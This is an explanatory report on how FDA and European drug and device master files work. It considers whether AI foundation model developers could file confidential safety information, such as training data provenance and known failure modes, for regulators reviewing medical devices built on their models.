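# Confidential safety files on AI models, modeled on drug and device master files

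## How drug and device master files work

A master file is a confidential file that a supplier submits to a regulator so that other companies can cite it in their applications. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps several kinds, including drug master files (DMFs), which cover ingredients, packaging and processes used for drugs, and device master files (MAFs), which cover components, materials and processes used for medical devices. European drug regulators run a related system that lets the company citing the file read part of it. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comment on a Foundation Model MAF, which Applied Clinical Trials (2026) described as a possible voluntary program for AI developers to file information confidentially for use in device reviews.

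In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc explained master files using the example of a gel capsule. A drug maker buys its capsules from another company, which may not want to reveal what is in them or how it makes them, since the customer could copy the recipe or take it to a cheaper rival. The FDA still needs to know, because patients will swallow the capsule along with the drug. With a master file, the capsule company sends its recipe to the FDA, and the drug maker can cite the file without seeing the recipe.

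The supplier that owns the file is called the holder. The company that cites the file when seeking permission for the finished product is called the applicant. The holder signs a letter of authorization to let the regulator use the file in reviewing a named applicant's submission.

For AI, the supplier is the model developer, the company that trains a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model that other companies build products on). The deployer builds a product on someone else's model and offers it for a particular use. Under FDA rules, the deployer of an AI medical device is the applicant. A deployer may also need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The model developer holds some of that evidence, much as the capsule company holds the recipe.

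### One drug file from submission to review

The binding rule on drug master files is a short federal regulation, 21 CFR 314.420, which FindLaw reproduces. Most of the working detail comes from nonbinding guidance, chiefly the FDA's *Drug Master Files* (1989) and a revision, the FDA's *Drug Master Files* (2019). The agency's guidance page, *Drug Master Files Guidance for Industry* (2019), still marks the revision as a draft. The FDA's *SOPP 8301* (2026), a staff procedure that the agency's biologics center put into effect on May 7, 2026, covers current practice.

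Suppose a chemical company makes the active ingredient of a tablet and wants to sell it to several tablet makers. The law doesn't require the company to submit a master file, but if it chooses to, it describes its manufacturing steps and controls and adds a cover letter, the addresses of its plants and a contact for the FDA. It also signs a statement of commitment that the file is current and that the company will comply with it. In 1989 companies sent all this to the FDA on paper, in duplicate, in volumes no more than two inches thick. Today most holders send it through an electronic gateway, in the format that drug applications use.

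FDA staff then check the paperwork for missing names, addresses and forms, but do not review the chemistry. Under the FDA's 1989 guideline, the agency assigned numbers to complete files and returned incomplete ones. Holders who file electronically now get the number in advance, and staff ask them for whatever is missing. In the biologics center, a project manager sends an acknowledgment letter within 30 days of taking on the file.

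At this point the file has a number, but in most cases nobody at the FDA has judged its contents. Active-ingredient files that support generic drugs are a partial exception. The holder pays a fee, and the FDA runs a completeness assessment, checking the file against a set of questions before listing it publicly as available for reference. This assessment does not replace the full scientific review, according to the FDA's *Types of Drug Master Files (DMFs)*.

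Next, the chemical company sends a letter of authorization to its own file at the FDA and gives a copy to the tablet maker, which includes it in its application. Each tablet maker needs its own letter and cannot rely on another applicant's by citing an application that cites the file. A company that cites its own master file still has to write a letter authorizing itself. The letter gives only the FDA's reviewers access to the file. The FDA's 2019 draft states that an authorized party gains no permission to view the file, although the holder and applicant may share whatever they like with each other.

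Reviewers read the technical contents only when an application cites the file and attaches the letter. They assess the file for the use proposed in that application, so the same ingredient file may be good enough for a tablet but not for a sterile injection. Reviewers may also read the file to prepare for an inspection, and inspectors may visit the holder's plant.

If the reviewers find that the file lacks something they need, the FDA sends the holder a deficiency letter and tells the applicant that the file cannot yet support the application. The FDA tells the applicant at most the general subject of the problem and gives the details only to the holder. After responding to the FDA, the holder should send the applicant a copy of the response's cover letter, so the applicant knows that the holder has responded without learning what was wrong or what the holder did about it.

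Reviewers at the FDA's biologics center sometimes find a master file adequate but want the holder to add something. Under the FDA's 2026 procedure, they then send an advice letter only to the holder, and the procedure does not call for them to tell the applicant. An applicant can therefore win approval using a file that the regulator thought could be improved, and not learn of the suggestion unless the holder mentions it.

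The FDA never approves or disapproves a DMF itself, a rule the 1989 guideline prints in capital letters. The agency decides on applications and uses the DMF as evidence in those decisions. A DMF number shows that a supplier deposited some documents with the FDA, but it has no regulatory standing of its own. A tablet maker choosing between two suppliers therefore learns little about quality from knowing that one has a DMF. It learns only slightly more if a competitor's product passed review with that DMF, because the review concerned the competitor's use.

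### Changes, annual reports and closure

A file goes out of date when the supplier changes its process. Under 21 CFR 314.420, a holder who adds, changes or deletes any information must notify in writing each person authorized to reference that information. The FDA wants this notice well before the change, so that applicants have time to amend their applications. Under its 2019 draft guidance, the notice should include enough detail for each applicant to determine which reporting procedure applies. In the FDA's biologics center, the cover letter for a technical change should now name the affected parties and confirm that the holder has told them. How much an applicant learns about the change still depends on what the holder chooses to put in the notice. FDA reviewers see the amendment itself, but they wait to review it until an applicant reports that it affects a product or a new application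 cites the file.

Each year, on the anniversary of the original filing, the holder sends the FDA a report. It lists the parties currently authorized, those no longer authorized, and the changes made in the past year, and it repeats the statement of commitment. Holders may not use the report to introduce changes they have not already reported, which require a separate amendment.

A holder can ask the FDA to close a file after telling every authorized party. The FDA can also close a file if the holder stops reporting and does not answer reminders. A closed file cannot support a new or amended application, and an applicant that relied on it has to replace the missing information. Under the FDA's 2019 draft, the holder revives a closed file by submitting a new one that refers to the old number. The biologics center will instead reactivate a closed file on an emailed request, and then expects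 an update.

When a holder stops responding, the FDA can delay review of the applications that cite the file, take action on those applications, or close the file. The holder may lose customers, but the applicant is left with a stalled product, even though it did not write the file and could not see it.

### The types of file and which survive

The 1989 guideline set out five types of DMF. Four are still in use.

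| Type | What the file covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | Manufacturing site, facilities, operating procedures, personnel | Discontinued in 2000 |
| II | Active ingredient, its intermediate stages and the materials for making them, or a finished drug | In use |
| III | Packaging material | In use |
| IV | Inactive ingredients, colorants and flavors | In use |
| V | Other reference information that the FDA agrees to accept | In use |

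Type I existed mainly to help FDA inspectors find their way around foreign plants. The 1989 guideline called for a map showing the nearest city and suggested an aerial photograph. A January 2000 rule eliminated Type I, which the regulation now lists as "reserved". Site information can go into a Type V file instead.

Type V covers information that falls outside Types II to IV. Typical uses include toxicology studies, as well as safety programs that several drug makers share. A company that wants to file a Type V must first write to the FDA's master file staff. Under the 2019 draft, the letter should explain why the company could not put the information in an application, which essentially means explaining why it is confidential. Plans for sterile manufacturing plants don't require a letter.

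Type V files have also begun to cover software. The FDA's *Type V DMFs for CDER-Led Combination Products Using Device Constituent Parts* (2019), another draft, deals with drug products that include a device part with electronics or software. The FDA notice *Use of a Type V Drug Master File for Model Master File* (2025), published in January, asked for comments on the model master file (MMF), a drug master file that holds a quantitative model and its validation. These models are computer simulations that generic drug makers use to support their applications. Covington's *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025) pointed out that the notice does not contain the term "artificial intelligence". The notice does show that the FDA was willing to consider letting a third party file a model, with the evidence that it works, for others to cite.

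### A letter that covers too much

The wording of the letter determines how much of a file an application relies on, and a careless letter can cause the application for a sound product to fail. *Letters of Authorization* (Johnson, 2026), a set of teaching slides by a supervisor in the FDA's drug center, works through an example with joke names. A holder called API by Scotty has a DMF for dilithium crystals. The file lists two factories, an established one and a new one that the FDA has never inspected. A generic drug maker, Drugs Are Us, buys crystals only from the established factory.

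The holder writes a letter authorizing Drugs Are Us to cite the file's information on dilithium crystals, with no further limit. By default, the FDA assumes that an applicant who cites a DMF cites all of it and uses every facility and process listed there. The reviewers therefore count the uninspected factory as part of the product's supply chain, and the agency declines to approve the application. Drugs Are Us objects that it does not use that factory, but the objection does not help as long as the letter remains in effect.

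The holder fixes the problem by adding one sentence to its letter, stating that the authorized party uses only material from the first factory, and the FDA approves the application. Nobody has inspected the second factory in the meantime, and nothing about the drug has changed. Johnson wrote on another slide that letters need updating whenever the facts behind them change.

The regulation lets holders be this precise. They may limit an authorization to particular drug products, and they must keep a list of exactly which information each party may cite. In its template, *Letter of Authorization*, the FDA asks for the specific products, items or processes, down to section and page numbers, though the standard wording covers any application the authorized party files. In the example, the applicant has the most to lose from a vague letter, but it has no right to read the file it would need to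 check the wording.

### Device files

The FDA's device center runs its own system on looser terms. The regulation on premarket approval of devices, 21 CFR 814.3(d), available on eCFR, defines a master file as a reference source that a person submits to the FDA. The file may contain detailed information on a facility, process, methodology or component used in making or packaging a device. The practical rules are on an FDA web page, *Device Master Files*. *Device Master Files* explains that the system exists because a supplier will show its trade secrets to the FDA but not to the device maker, as in the gel capsule example.

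An MAF has no specific content requirements, whereas the holder of a Type II drug file has guidelines for presenting its manufacturing process and stability data. An MAF only has to have real substance and contain something that could reasonably be considered a trade secret or confidential commercial information. The usual subjects are manufacturing facilities and controls, materials and subassemblies, packaging, contract work such as sterilization, and data from laboratory or clinical studies. The FDA may inspect the holder's operations, and if the FDA's manufacturing-quality rules for devices apply to the holder, the file must address them.

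Drug and device master files also differ in where the holder sends the letter of authorization. The holder of a drug file sends the letter to the FDA and a copy to the customer. The holder of a device file gives the letter to the customer, which the FDA calls the client, and should not send it to the device center. The client puts the original in its own submission. The sample letter names the file, the kind of submission and the client's device, and the holder may add further restrictions.

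Device and drug files differ more after approval. Once the FDA has referred to an MAF and approved the client's application, the holder cannot withdraw its authorization. The 2019 draft on drug files describes how a holder withdraws permission, by sending a letter to the file and notifying the applicant, and sets no comparable limit. The device rule prevents a supplier from withdrawing the evidence for a product already on sale, but it does not require the supplier to keep making the component or to keep making it the same way.

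The client's main risk is that the MAF holder changes its product or process. The FDA tells holders to notify clients before making such changes, because a client could otherwise end up selling a device that differs from the one the agency approved, which could affect its legal compliance and product liability. An incomplete or inaccurate MAF can also damage the client's application. Federal law requires an application for premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route for devices, to fully describe how the device is made, and the regulation treats everything the application incorporates by reference as part of it. Under the same regulation, silence or an omission may count as a false statement of material fact, even if unintended. Together, these definitions suggest that a gap in the supplier's file could count as a gap in the client's application, whether or not the client could have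 known of it.

The rules for device master files vary within the FDA. The biologics center, which reviews some devices, classifies every device master file it receives as Type V and expects the holder to put a copy of the letter of authorization in the file, as the holder of a drug master file would.

### The European open and closed parts

In the American system, an applicant may know nothing about the file's contents. European regulators do not accept this for drug ingredients. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on Active Substance Master File Procedure* (2018), the holder physically divides the file into an Applicant's Part, which the applicant sees, and a Restricted Part, which only the regulator sees.

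The guideline assigns each heading to the open part, the closed part or both. The open part has the substance's structure and properties, its impurities, its specification (the tests it must pass and the limits), the test methods and their validation, results from actual batches, and stability data. It also has a flow chart and short description of how the holder makes the substance. The closed part has the detailed process, the control of raw materials, the validation of the process and the history of its development. A holder may keep information about an impurity in the closed part if the impurity relates to the detailed process and the holder can justify why nobody needs to control it in the final substance.

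The open part must contain enough information for the applicant to take full responsibility for judging whether the specification controls the ingredient's quality in the applicant's particular product. The holder first decides what goes in the open and closed parts, but the regulator can ask the holder to amend the open part if it thinks too much has been withheld.

The applicant puts a copy of the open part in its own dossier, sets its own specification and supplies its own batch results. It also adds tests that its product needs but the supplier's other customers may not need, such as particle size or sterility. The open part remains confidential from everyone else. A letter of access, the European counterpart of the letter of authorization, names the product and permits the regulator to consult the file. The holder also promises in the letter to keep batches consistent and accepts that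 European authorities may share their assessments of the file with each other.

The holder may not change the file without informing every applicant and authority concerned. Each company with a product on the market must then report the change through a formal procedure. When a company renews its authorization after five years, it declares that it has kept its methods up to date, which requires asking its suppliers.

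European regulators do not allow the split for biological active substances, which come from living systems, so these substances cannot have an active substance master file. EMA reasons that testing the substance is not enough to establish its quality, which also requires extensive knowledge of the production process and its control, and that an applicant without full access to that knowledge could not take responsibility for the medicine. A plasma master file may belong to another company, but the applicant must then receive the whole file.

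The FDA takes much the same position. In its 2019 draft, the agency said it generally expects the holder of a biologics license to know and control the manufacturing process. A rule that took effect in March 2024 made this practice a regulation. With certain exceptions, a license application for a biological product may not cite a master file for its active substance, its intermediates or the finished product. Sponsors of early clinical trials may still cite one. In both Europe and the United States, then, the case for a secret file is strongest where the customer can learn what it needs to know by testing what it buys.

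### What disclosure law protects

Master files are US federal agency records, so anyone may request them under the Freedom of Information Act. Whether the information in a file is protected depends on its content. For drug master files, 21 CFR 314.420 applies the FDA's general disclosure rules, which also govern what an authorized applicant may see. The contents of a device master file are open to disclosure unless the agency determines that they are trade secrets or confidential commercial or financial information, or another law forbids their release. The FDA advises holders to mark the passages they consider confidential. Including material in a master file does not protect it if it is already public, such as a published article or a specification sheet that the holder gives to potential customers.

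Reviewers' memos could also reveal secrets, because the public can request them. Reviewers in the biologics center therefore typically write two memos. The memo on the application identifies the master file and records whether the file was adequate for its purpose. The analysis of the file goes in a separate memo, which the center stores only with the master file.

For devices that need premarket approval, the regulation on eCFR sets out when the FDA can disclose data, and it treats any master file that an application cites as part of that application's file. Before a decision, the FDA generally keeps the data confidential, though it may release a summary of some safety and effectiveness data if a pending public issue calls for it. Once it approves or refuses the device, it publishes a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness information behind the decision, which no other company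 may use to prove its own device safe. At that point it also makes available any test protocols that are not trade secrets, along with adverse reaction reports and consumer complaints, after removing trade secrets and personal details from them.

The FDA gives the strongest protection to manufacturing methods, quality control procedures, formulas and sales figures. It withholds them unless someone has already made them public, or the applicant has abandoned the device and they no longer count as trade secrets or confidential commercial information. Safety and effectiveness data are less protected. Any of these data not yet disclosed, including a supplier's, become available to the public if the applicant abandons the application, the FDA makes a final decision to refuse or withdraw approval, or the FDA moves the device to another regulatory class. The FDA still withholds anything that qualifies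 as a trade secret or confidential commercial information.

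## The case for confidential files on AI models

A company that builds a medical device on someone else's AI model has to prove that the device is safe and effective, but the model developer holds much of the information needed to do so. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for a November meeting of the agency's digital health advisers, describes this problem more fully than any other official source.

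The FDA explained that developers seldom make a foundation model for a single product or intend it as a medical device, and that a different company usually adapts it for medical use. That company may find it hard to get details of the model's architecture (its internal design), training methods, or training data. The training sets are so large that even the developer typically cannot know everything in them.

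The FDA may need this information anyway. It expected some applications would have to cover the foundation model's architecture, training methods and datasets, which it conceded "may not be trivial for a manufacturer to obtain". Testing the finished device cannot fully replace this information, because users can type anything and a small change in wording can change the answer. The FDA also pointed to its existing position that a device maker using off-the-shelf software gives up control over how that software develops but remains responsible for the device.

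Innolitics, a consultancy that takes medical software through FDA review, encountered the gap with a product called Contrast Llama. Innolitics' *Foundation Models (LLM, LAM, LVM, LxM) and FDA Clearance* (2024) reproduces the exchange. The product would report to other imaging software which part of the body a CT scan showed and whether the patient had received contrast dye. Llama 2, a language model Meta had released for download, would read the scan's text labels, and a second model would analyze the images. Innolitics had trained neither model.

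The FDA asked for an engineering description of both models, including the number of layers, the training and tuning methods, how the developers had sampled their data, and how that data broke down by patient demographics and disease. The agency noted that some items might apply only to the image model. Innolitics could run Llama 2 on its own hardware with the weights frozen, which a deployer that rents a model over the internet cannot do. But even a deployer that has the weights cannot tell from them what data the developer used for training.

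Model developers publish little of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers annually on how much they disclose, reports an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and the inclusion of companies not scored before. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. They were more willing to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often gave few details of the methods.

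Drug companies have a similar problem. The FDA's draft guidance on AI in drug development and manufacturing describes documentation that could include details of a model's training and test data. Covington's *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance* (2025) points out that drug companies often use models from outside developers, a situation the draft does not directly address.

### Earlier invitations to file software

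The FDA had a way to receive such information long before generative AI. Its guidance *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023) first appeared in September 1999. According to a summary of the guidance's section on device master files by RegDesk, a company that sells regulatory software, device makers often cannot get information on how a supplier developed and validated its software. A supplier that wants to sell to device makers but keep this information confidential can send it directly to the FDA.

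FDA staff suggested something similar when they met Innolitics about Contrast Llama, a product built on a language model. Innolitics wanted other device makers to use the product to screen out scans that their own software could not handle. According to the minutes, the FDA said the firm might consider the master file program, so that those companies could use the product as a component. Applicants write the minutes of such meetings and the FDA revises them, so the agency had a chance to correct the remark. However, the remark was only one line about one low-risk product, and the file would have belonged to Innolitics, which did not know how Meta had trained Llama 2.

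The next precedent was a January 2025 notice from the FDA's drug side on model master files for computer simulations. In a March 2025 webinar, the FDA explained how generic drug makers might use these files in their applications. Covington reported that a developer can ask the agency for advice before submitting a file.

In July 2025 the Covington lawyers suggested using model master files for AI models from outside developers. A drug company that relies on such a model must document it for the FDA and may need to run further tests on it. The developer may be unable, or for commercial reasons unwilling, to give the company enough access. With a master file, the developer could give the information to the FDA instead. The lawyers saw some overlap between the simulations in the January notice and the AI models in the FDA's draft guidance, since both include models that predict how a drug moves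 through the body.

The lawyers also asked whether a master file could give the FDA access to a developer's documentation when drug companies use its AI to monitor side effects after a drug goes on sale. A master file normally supports an application, but companies generally keep the documentation of this monitoring for inspectors instead of submitting it, so there may be no application to cite the file. The lawyers warned developers that the FDA publishes a quarterly list of drug master files, so a company cannot count on keeping the existence of its file secret.

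As far as the lawyers knew, the FDA had not said publicly whether model master files could be used beyond generic drugs. Thirteen months later, the agency's device center took up a similar idea for foundation models.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA's device center released a 30-page discussion paper on generative AI devices, with 26 questions. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists foundation model master files as one of the discussion paper's five subjects. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's definition of generative AI as models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce new text, images or other content. The FDA took comments until October 19 and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

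The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no legal force. The agency states on its web page for the paper that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy, and does not set out what evidence the FDA will expect in future applications. The agency also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers for the approaches it discusses.

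Formal policy could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) compares the new discussion paper with one on AI devices that the FDA issued in 2019 and followed with an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years after that. As early as 2020, before that guidance and before Congress authorized the practice, the FDA accepted plans in which device makers described future changes in advance so that they would not need a new submission for each one. A model developer could probably also submit a master file before guidance is issued, since the device master file program already exists and sets no specific content requirements.

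Most of the FDA's discussion paper is about the finished device. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA restates that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". It suggests rating each function of a device on two scales. The first runs from giving general information, through directing the user to act, to acting without supervision. The second measures how much harm could result from relying on a wrong answer. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy rates low, while advice on adjusting a dose of long-acting insulin rates high, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make the insulin advice less directive.

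The evidence required would depend on the rating, although Covington noted that the FDA has not explained how much each part of the grid would require. The general method resembles the way doctors in training are examined. A deployer would first run its device through a large set of tests outside the clinic. The FDA lists ten areas to test, including recognizing emergencies, staying within the device's intended scope when a user tries to get it to go further, calculating doses, and working equally well across dialects and levels of literacy. The experts who grade the answers should be independent of both the deployer and the model developer.

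The deployer would then confirm the results under clinical conditions. For some devices, running the software on old patient records, or alongside real care with its answers hidden from staff, might be enough. Others might need a prospective study. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the deployer monitors the device closely afterward.

At both stages, the deployer tests the device as it will reach users, "and not the foundation model standing alone". Proponents of master files therefore have to explain what information about the model would add.

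### What a Foundation Model MAF would contain

Part of the FDA's reason is that a foundation model helps determine how the device built on it behaves. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the model can affect which questions the device refuses, what content it allows, how it formats its answers and which version is running. The deployer is responsible for all of this but may have little information about it.

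The FDA therefore asks whether model developers, and the platforms that provide access to models, could voluntarily send it this information through the existing device master file program. They might submit model cards or system cards, documents in which developers describe a model and its test results. An FDA footnote, summarized by Innolitics, lists what the file might include. The table below combines that list with Hall Render's. The right-hand column shows how each item might be used for an imagined app that advises people with diabetes on insulin doses.

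| Possible contents of the file | What reviewers of an insulin app might use it for |
|---|---|
| Architecture and supported uses | To see whether the developer meant the model for anything like dosing advice |
| Training data provenance (where the data came from) | To judge whether the app's test questions could have been in the training data |
| Known limitations and health care failure modes | To check that the deployer tested for errors the developer already knows about, such as confused units |
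| Health care benchmark results, including results by patient subgroup | To find groups for whom the model performs worse |
| Safety guardrails | To learn when the model refuses to answer, and whether a refusal could hold back urgent advice |
| Update commitments | To see how much warning the deployer would get before the model changes |
| Availability of audit logs | To know whether anyone could reconstruct the app's answers after a patient came to harm |

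Training data is the item that device testing is least able to replace. A foundation model may have trained on the questions in a public medical test, in which case a high score is weak evidence of how it handles new patients. The FDA lists this problem, called data contamination, among the weaknesses of public benchmarks. A deployer can avoid it by collecting fresh cases, as Innolitics advised in 2024. But Innolitics also reads the paper as open to shared benchmarks that many companies would use, and the more widely a test circulates, the more likely it is to end up in training data. A regulator that knew where the training data came from could at least judge how likely contamination was.

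Known failure modes are also useful, because the developer has probably seen its model fail in far more settings than any one deployer has. If the developer reports in the file that the model mixes up units in long medical histories, the FDA can ask whether the deployer tested long histories. Without the file, reviewers would have to think of the problem themselves or hope that the deployer had.

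The deployer would cite the file by including the model developer's letter of authorization in its own application, as with any device master file. FDA reviewers could then read the file alongside the deployer's test results.

Under the proposal, submitting a file on a model would not authorize the model for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials reported. The deployer would still have to prove that its device is safe and effective with its particular settings, users and purpose. If the insulin app gave dangerous advice in testing, an excellent file on the model would not make the application acceptable. Hall Render advises device companies to keep negotiating with their suppliers over audit rights, fixed model versions and notice of updates, because a master file would not replace any of these.

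The FDA acknowledges two problems with its idea. Developers may have "limited incentive to disclose", and the agency asks what would make a voluntary file useful despite that. Developers can also change a model after the FDA has reviewed a device that uses it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency wants comments on how device makers should detect and evaluate such changes.

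### Whether the FDA has cleared a generative AI device

The need for these files depends partly on how many generative AI devices there are, and sources disagree on whether there are any. Innolitics reported that the FDA cleared a product from the company UpDoc (K253281) on December 23, 2025. The clearance came through the 510(k) process, which is for low- and moderate-risk devices similar to one already legally on sale. After the discussion paper came out, the trade publication MedTech Dive wrote that no medical device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way".

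The disagreement seems to be mostly about what counts as a generative AI device. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a language model that handles the conversation, with a fixed protocol behind it and a clinician supervising. The FDA's 2024 background paper counted a device as generative AI-enabled if the AI was integral to its output or functionality. UpDoc's product meets that definition if the conversation is integral to the device, but it may not qualify if the test is whether the model makes the medical decision. MedTech Dive was also writing about products on the market, and a product can have clearance without being on the market.

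The FDA has cleared at least one device that contains a large language model. Innolitics gives a date and a clearance number that anyone can look up, so its account is more reliable than MedTech Dive's. MedTech Dive's statement is too broad unless it refers only to devices in which the model itself makes the medical judgment, or only to devices already in use.

Counts of foundation models in medicine can add to the confusion. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* identifies 14 cleared devices that use or build on foundation model architectures. Many of these appear to analyze images or heart signals, which does not necessarily involve generating anything. The evidence is also uneven, since Innolitics found the words "foundation model" for only two of the devices, both from Aidoc, and inferred the architecture of eight from press releases, published research or the range of tasks the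 device performs.

UpDoc got clearance eight months before the FDA published its idea for a Foundation Model MAF, so a deployer can get clearance without the new program. Limiting the model's role may help. If fixed rules make the medical decision, reviewers have less reason to ask what the model learned in training. A file from the developer would be more useful to a deployer whose model works out the advice itself, because that deployer cannot narrow the reviewers' questions in this way.

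### What the files could gain

The first benefit proponents claim is that model developers could keep their secrets, as the capsule maker does. Developers now often have to either tell every customer where their training data came from or tell nobody, but a master file would let them tell only the FDA.

A single file could also serve many products. Suppose twenty companies build devices on the same model. Without a file, each has to question the developer and write its own description, and the FDA receives twenty accounts that may be incomplete or contradict one another. With a file, the developer writes one account and signs a letter for each company. Hall Render expects this to reduce duplicate submissions and make reviews more consistent, since reviewers of different devices would start from the same facts. Most of this benefit would come later, because the FDA has cleared few devices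 of this kind so far.

Smaller companies might gain the most. A large device maker may have enough buying power to get technical details written into its contract, but a startup that rents the same model on standard terms probably does not. The file would give the reviewers of the startup's device the same information. Innolitics thinks model developers could compete by making FDA review easier for their customers. It had argued in 2024 that developers who publish summaries of their training data already make their customers' devices easier to clear.

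Master files would also give the FDA a way to get information about the models that might go into devices. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, the lawyer who made the gel capsule comparison, told MedTech Dive the same, Morrison Foerster reported. The FDA now learns about a foundation model only through applications for particular devices, and each deployer knows only about its own device. If twenty applications cited the same file, the agency would know that the twenty devices shared a model. If reviewers of one device then found that the model misread pediatric doses, they could check the other nineteen for the same fault.

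## The case for evidence the deployer holds itself

With a master file, the FDA would learn about a model's training and known faults, but the deployer would not. If an insulin app then recommended a dangerous dose, the deployer would be responsible for a product that the FDA understood better than it did. A rival view is that whoever is responsible for a product should hold the evidence for it. Some who take this view want the model developer to disclose information to the deployer. Others want the deployer to test its finished product and give little weight to evidence about the model alone.

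The American College of Radiology (ACR) came close to asking for disclosure when it testified to the FDA's digital health advisers that descriptions of generative AI devices should include "mandatory detailed documentation of foundation model origins and training data". The deployer writes the device description, so it would have to get this documentation from the model developer unless the FDA let it cite a confidential file instead.

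### The FDA's limit on master files for biologics

The best precedent for disclosure is the FDA's 2024 rule, *Biologics License Applications and Master Files*. It generally bars anyone seeking a license for a biologic, such as an antibody or vaccine, from citing a supplier's file on the medicine or its active substance.

The FDA's reasons concern how biologics are made. A biologic's effect depends on features such as the order of its amino acids and how it folds, and small changes in manufacturing, even in temperature, can alter them. The agency considers it generally impractical for a company to confirm a biologic's quality without complete knowledge of the manufacturing process and control over it. Without these, the company cannot independently find and reduce risks to quality. The agency also found that splitting the information between a license application and a master file creates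 a risk that is "very difficult to mitigate".

The FDA would see all the information either way, since its reviewers can read the master file. It objects that the license holder would not see it. Supporters of disclosure can make the same objection to a Foundation Model MAF.

Three commenters asked the FDA to decide case by case whether to allow master files, and one of them suggested allowing them wherever they did not increase the risk to patients. The agency conceded that some biologics pose somewhat less risk, but it kept a single rule, partly so that companies would know early what to expect. Another commenter argued that the FDA could address safety concerns by rejecting an application or requiring studies after approval. The agency replied that these measures come only after a company has developed its product and applied for a license.

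The rule has several exceptions. One covers products that combine a biologic with an ordinary drug, such as an antibody joined to a cancer-killing chemical. The applicant may cite a master file for the chemical but not for the antibody. The FDA reasoned that the chemical is often simple and uniform enough for the applicant to check by testing. The applicant must still plan for the risk of not knowing how its supplier makes the chemical. Applicants may also cite master files for materials such as stabilizers and containers.

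Some older products are exempt too. In March 2020, a change in US law reclassified certain medicines as biologics, though the FDA had originally approved them as ordinary drugs. Companies that already relied on a supplier's master file for these products may continue to do so. Some of the products had been on the market for decades without overt safety concerns, and banning this reliance might have caused shortages. Many of the companies had also learned enough about their products to control their quality. A company that develops a new copy of one of these medicines has no such history and is not allowed to cite the same master file.

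The FDA exempts clinical trials because they expose fewer people and investigators watch the participants closely. Without this exemption, a company might not invest in manufacturing for a product that could still fail. By the time it applies for a license, however, the company must know the manufacturing process and control it directly.

The license holder can share production with other manufacturers under what the FDA calls cooperative manufacturing arrangements, as long as it takes responsibility for meeting the agency's standards.

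### Whether a trained model is closer to a biologic

If secrecy is acceptable only where the buyer can verify a product by testing it, a large AI model is closer to a biologic than to a simple chemical. A chemist can identify a simple compound and measure its impurities, but no comparable tests would let a deployer establish everything a language model will do. As Eglovitch reported, the FDA's discussion paper concedes that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual representative testing to be practical. A model's behavior also depends heavily on the process used to make it, because the developer produces that behavior through training rather than writing it line by line.

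A model is easier to keep consistent than a biologic. A biologics manufacturer has to make new batches, any of which may differ from the last, while a model developer can train a model once and run exact copies indefinitely. If the developer keeps that version available, the deployer has less need to control the training process. The deployer may still need to know what happened during training, since an exact copy has the same hidden faults as the original.

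Developers often do not keep a model version fixed for long. The FDA has described foundation models as "intended to change rapidly over time". A deployer will therefore seldom have the decades of experience that helped justify the exemption for older biologics.

Applied literally to AI, the biologics rule would exclude almost every deployer. Deployers would need complete knowledge of the training process and direct control over it, which a startup renting a model does not have. Even Innolitics, which could run Llama 2 on its own hardware, would have failed. Only companies that trained their own models could easily comply.

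The precedent therefore supports a more limited duty to give the deployer enough information to judge whether the model suits its product, much as the open part of a European file does for a drug ingredient. For the insulin app, that might mean known errors in arithmetic and units, test results for different groups of patients, and notice of changes. The duty need not cover the training code.

### The drug industry's reply

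Europe's main trade association for drug companies, the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA), thinks the limit is too strict even for biologics. Its position paper *Expanding Master Files for human medicinal products in the EU/EEA*, which also represents Vaccines Europe and the vaccine funder CEPI, argues that European rules discourage companies from working together because suppliers cannot protect their secrets.

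One of EFPIA's examples is a contract manufacturer that has developed its own nutrient mixture for growing cells. The mixture keeps more cells alive and helps them produce more of a medicine. Under current rules, the manufacturer must reveal the recipe to the company applying for approval, or that company cannot use the mixture. EFPIA would let the manufacturer put the recipe in a confidential file. The applicant would still see data showing that the process works and how the manufacturer controls it.

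EFPIA proposes two kinds of file. The first would extend the existing European system, with its open and closed parts, to biologics and other materials used to make medicines. The second, a platform technology master file, would cover methods and data that apply to many products. European regulators adopted a similar file for veterinary vaccines in 2022.

A platform file could, for example, hold data on how long a family of similar antibodies remains stable. A company with a new antibody of the same type could cite the file to support a longer shelf life than its own data yet justifies. The company would have to explain why the older data applied to its product, then confirm the predicted shelf life with continuing tests. Regulators would review and certify the file once, then review only updates.

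EFPIA's platform file is fairly similar to a file on a foundation model, since both would hold evidence about a shared technology for use in many products. But EFPIA wants regulators to certify the platform file, whereas a Foundation Model MAF would not amount to approval of the model. Under EFPIA's proposal, applicants would also get an open part of the file with everything they needed to judge whether it applied to their product. The FDA's device master file system does not require an open part.

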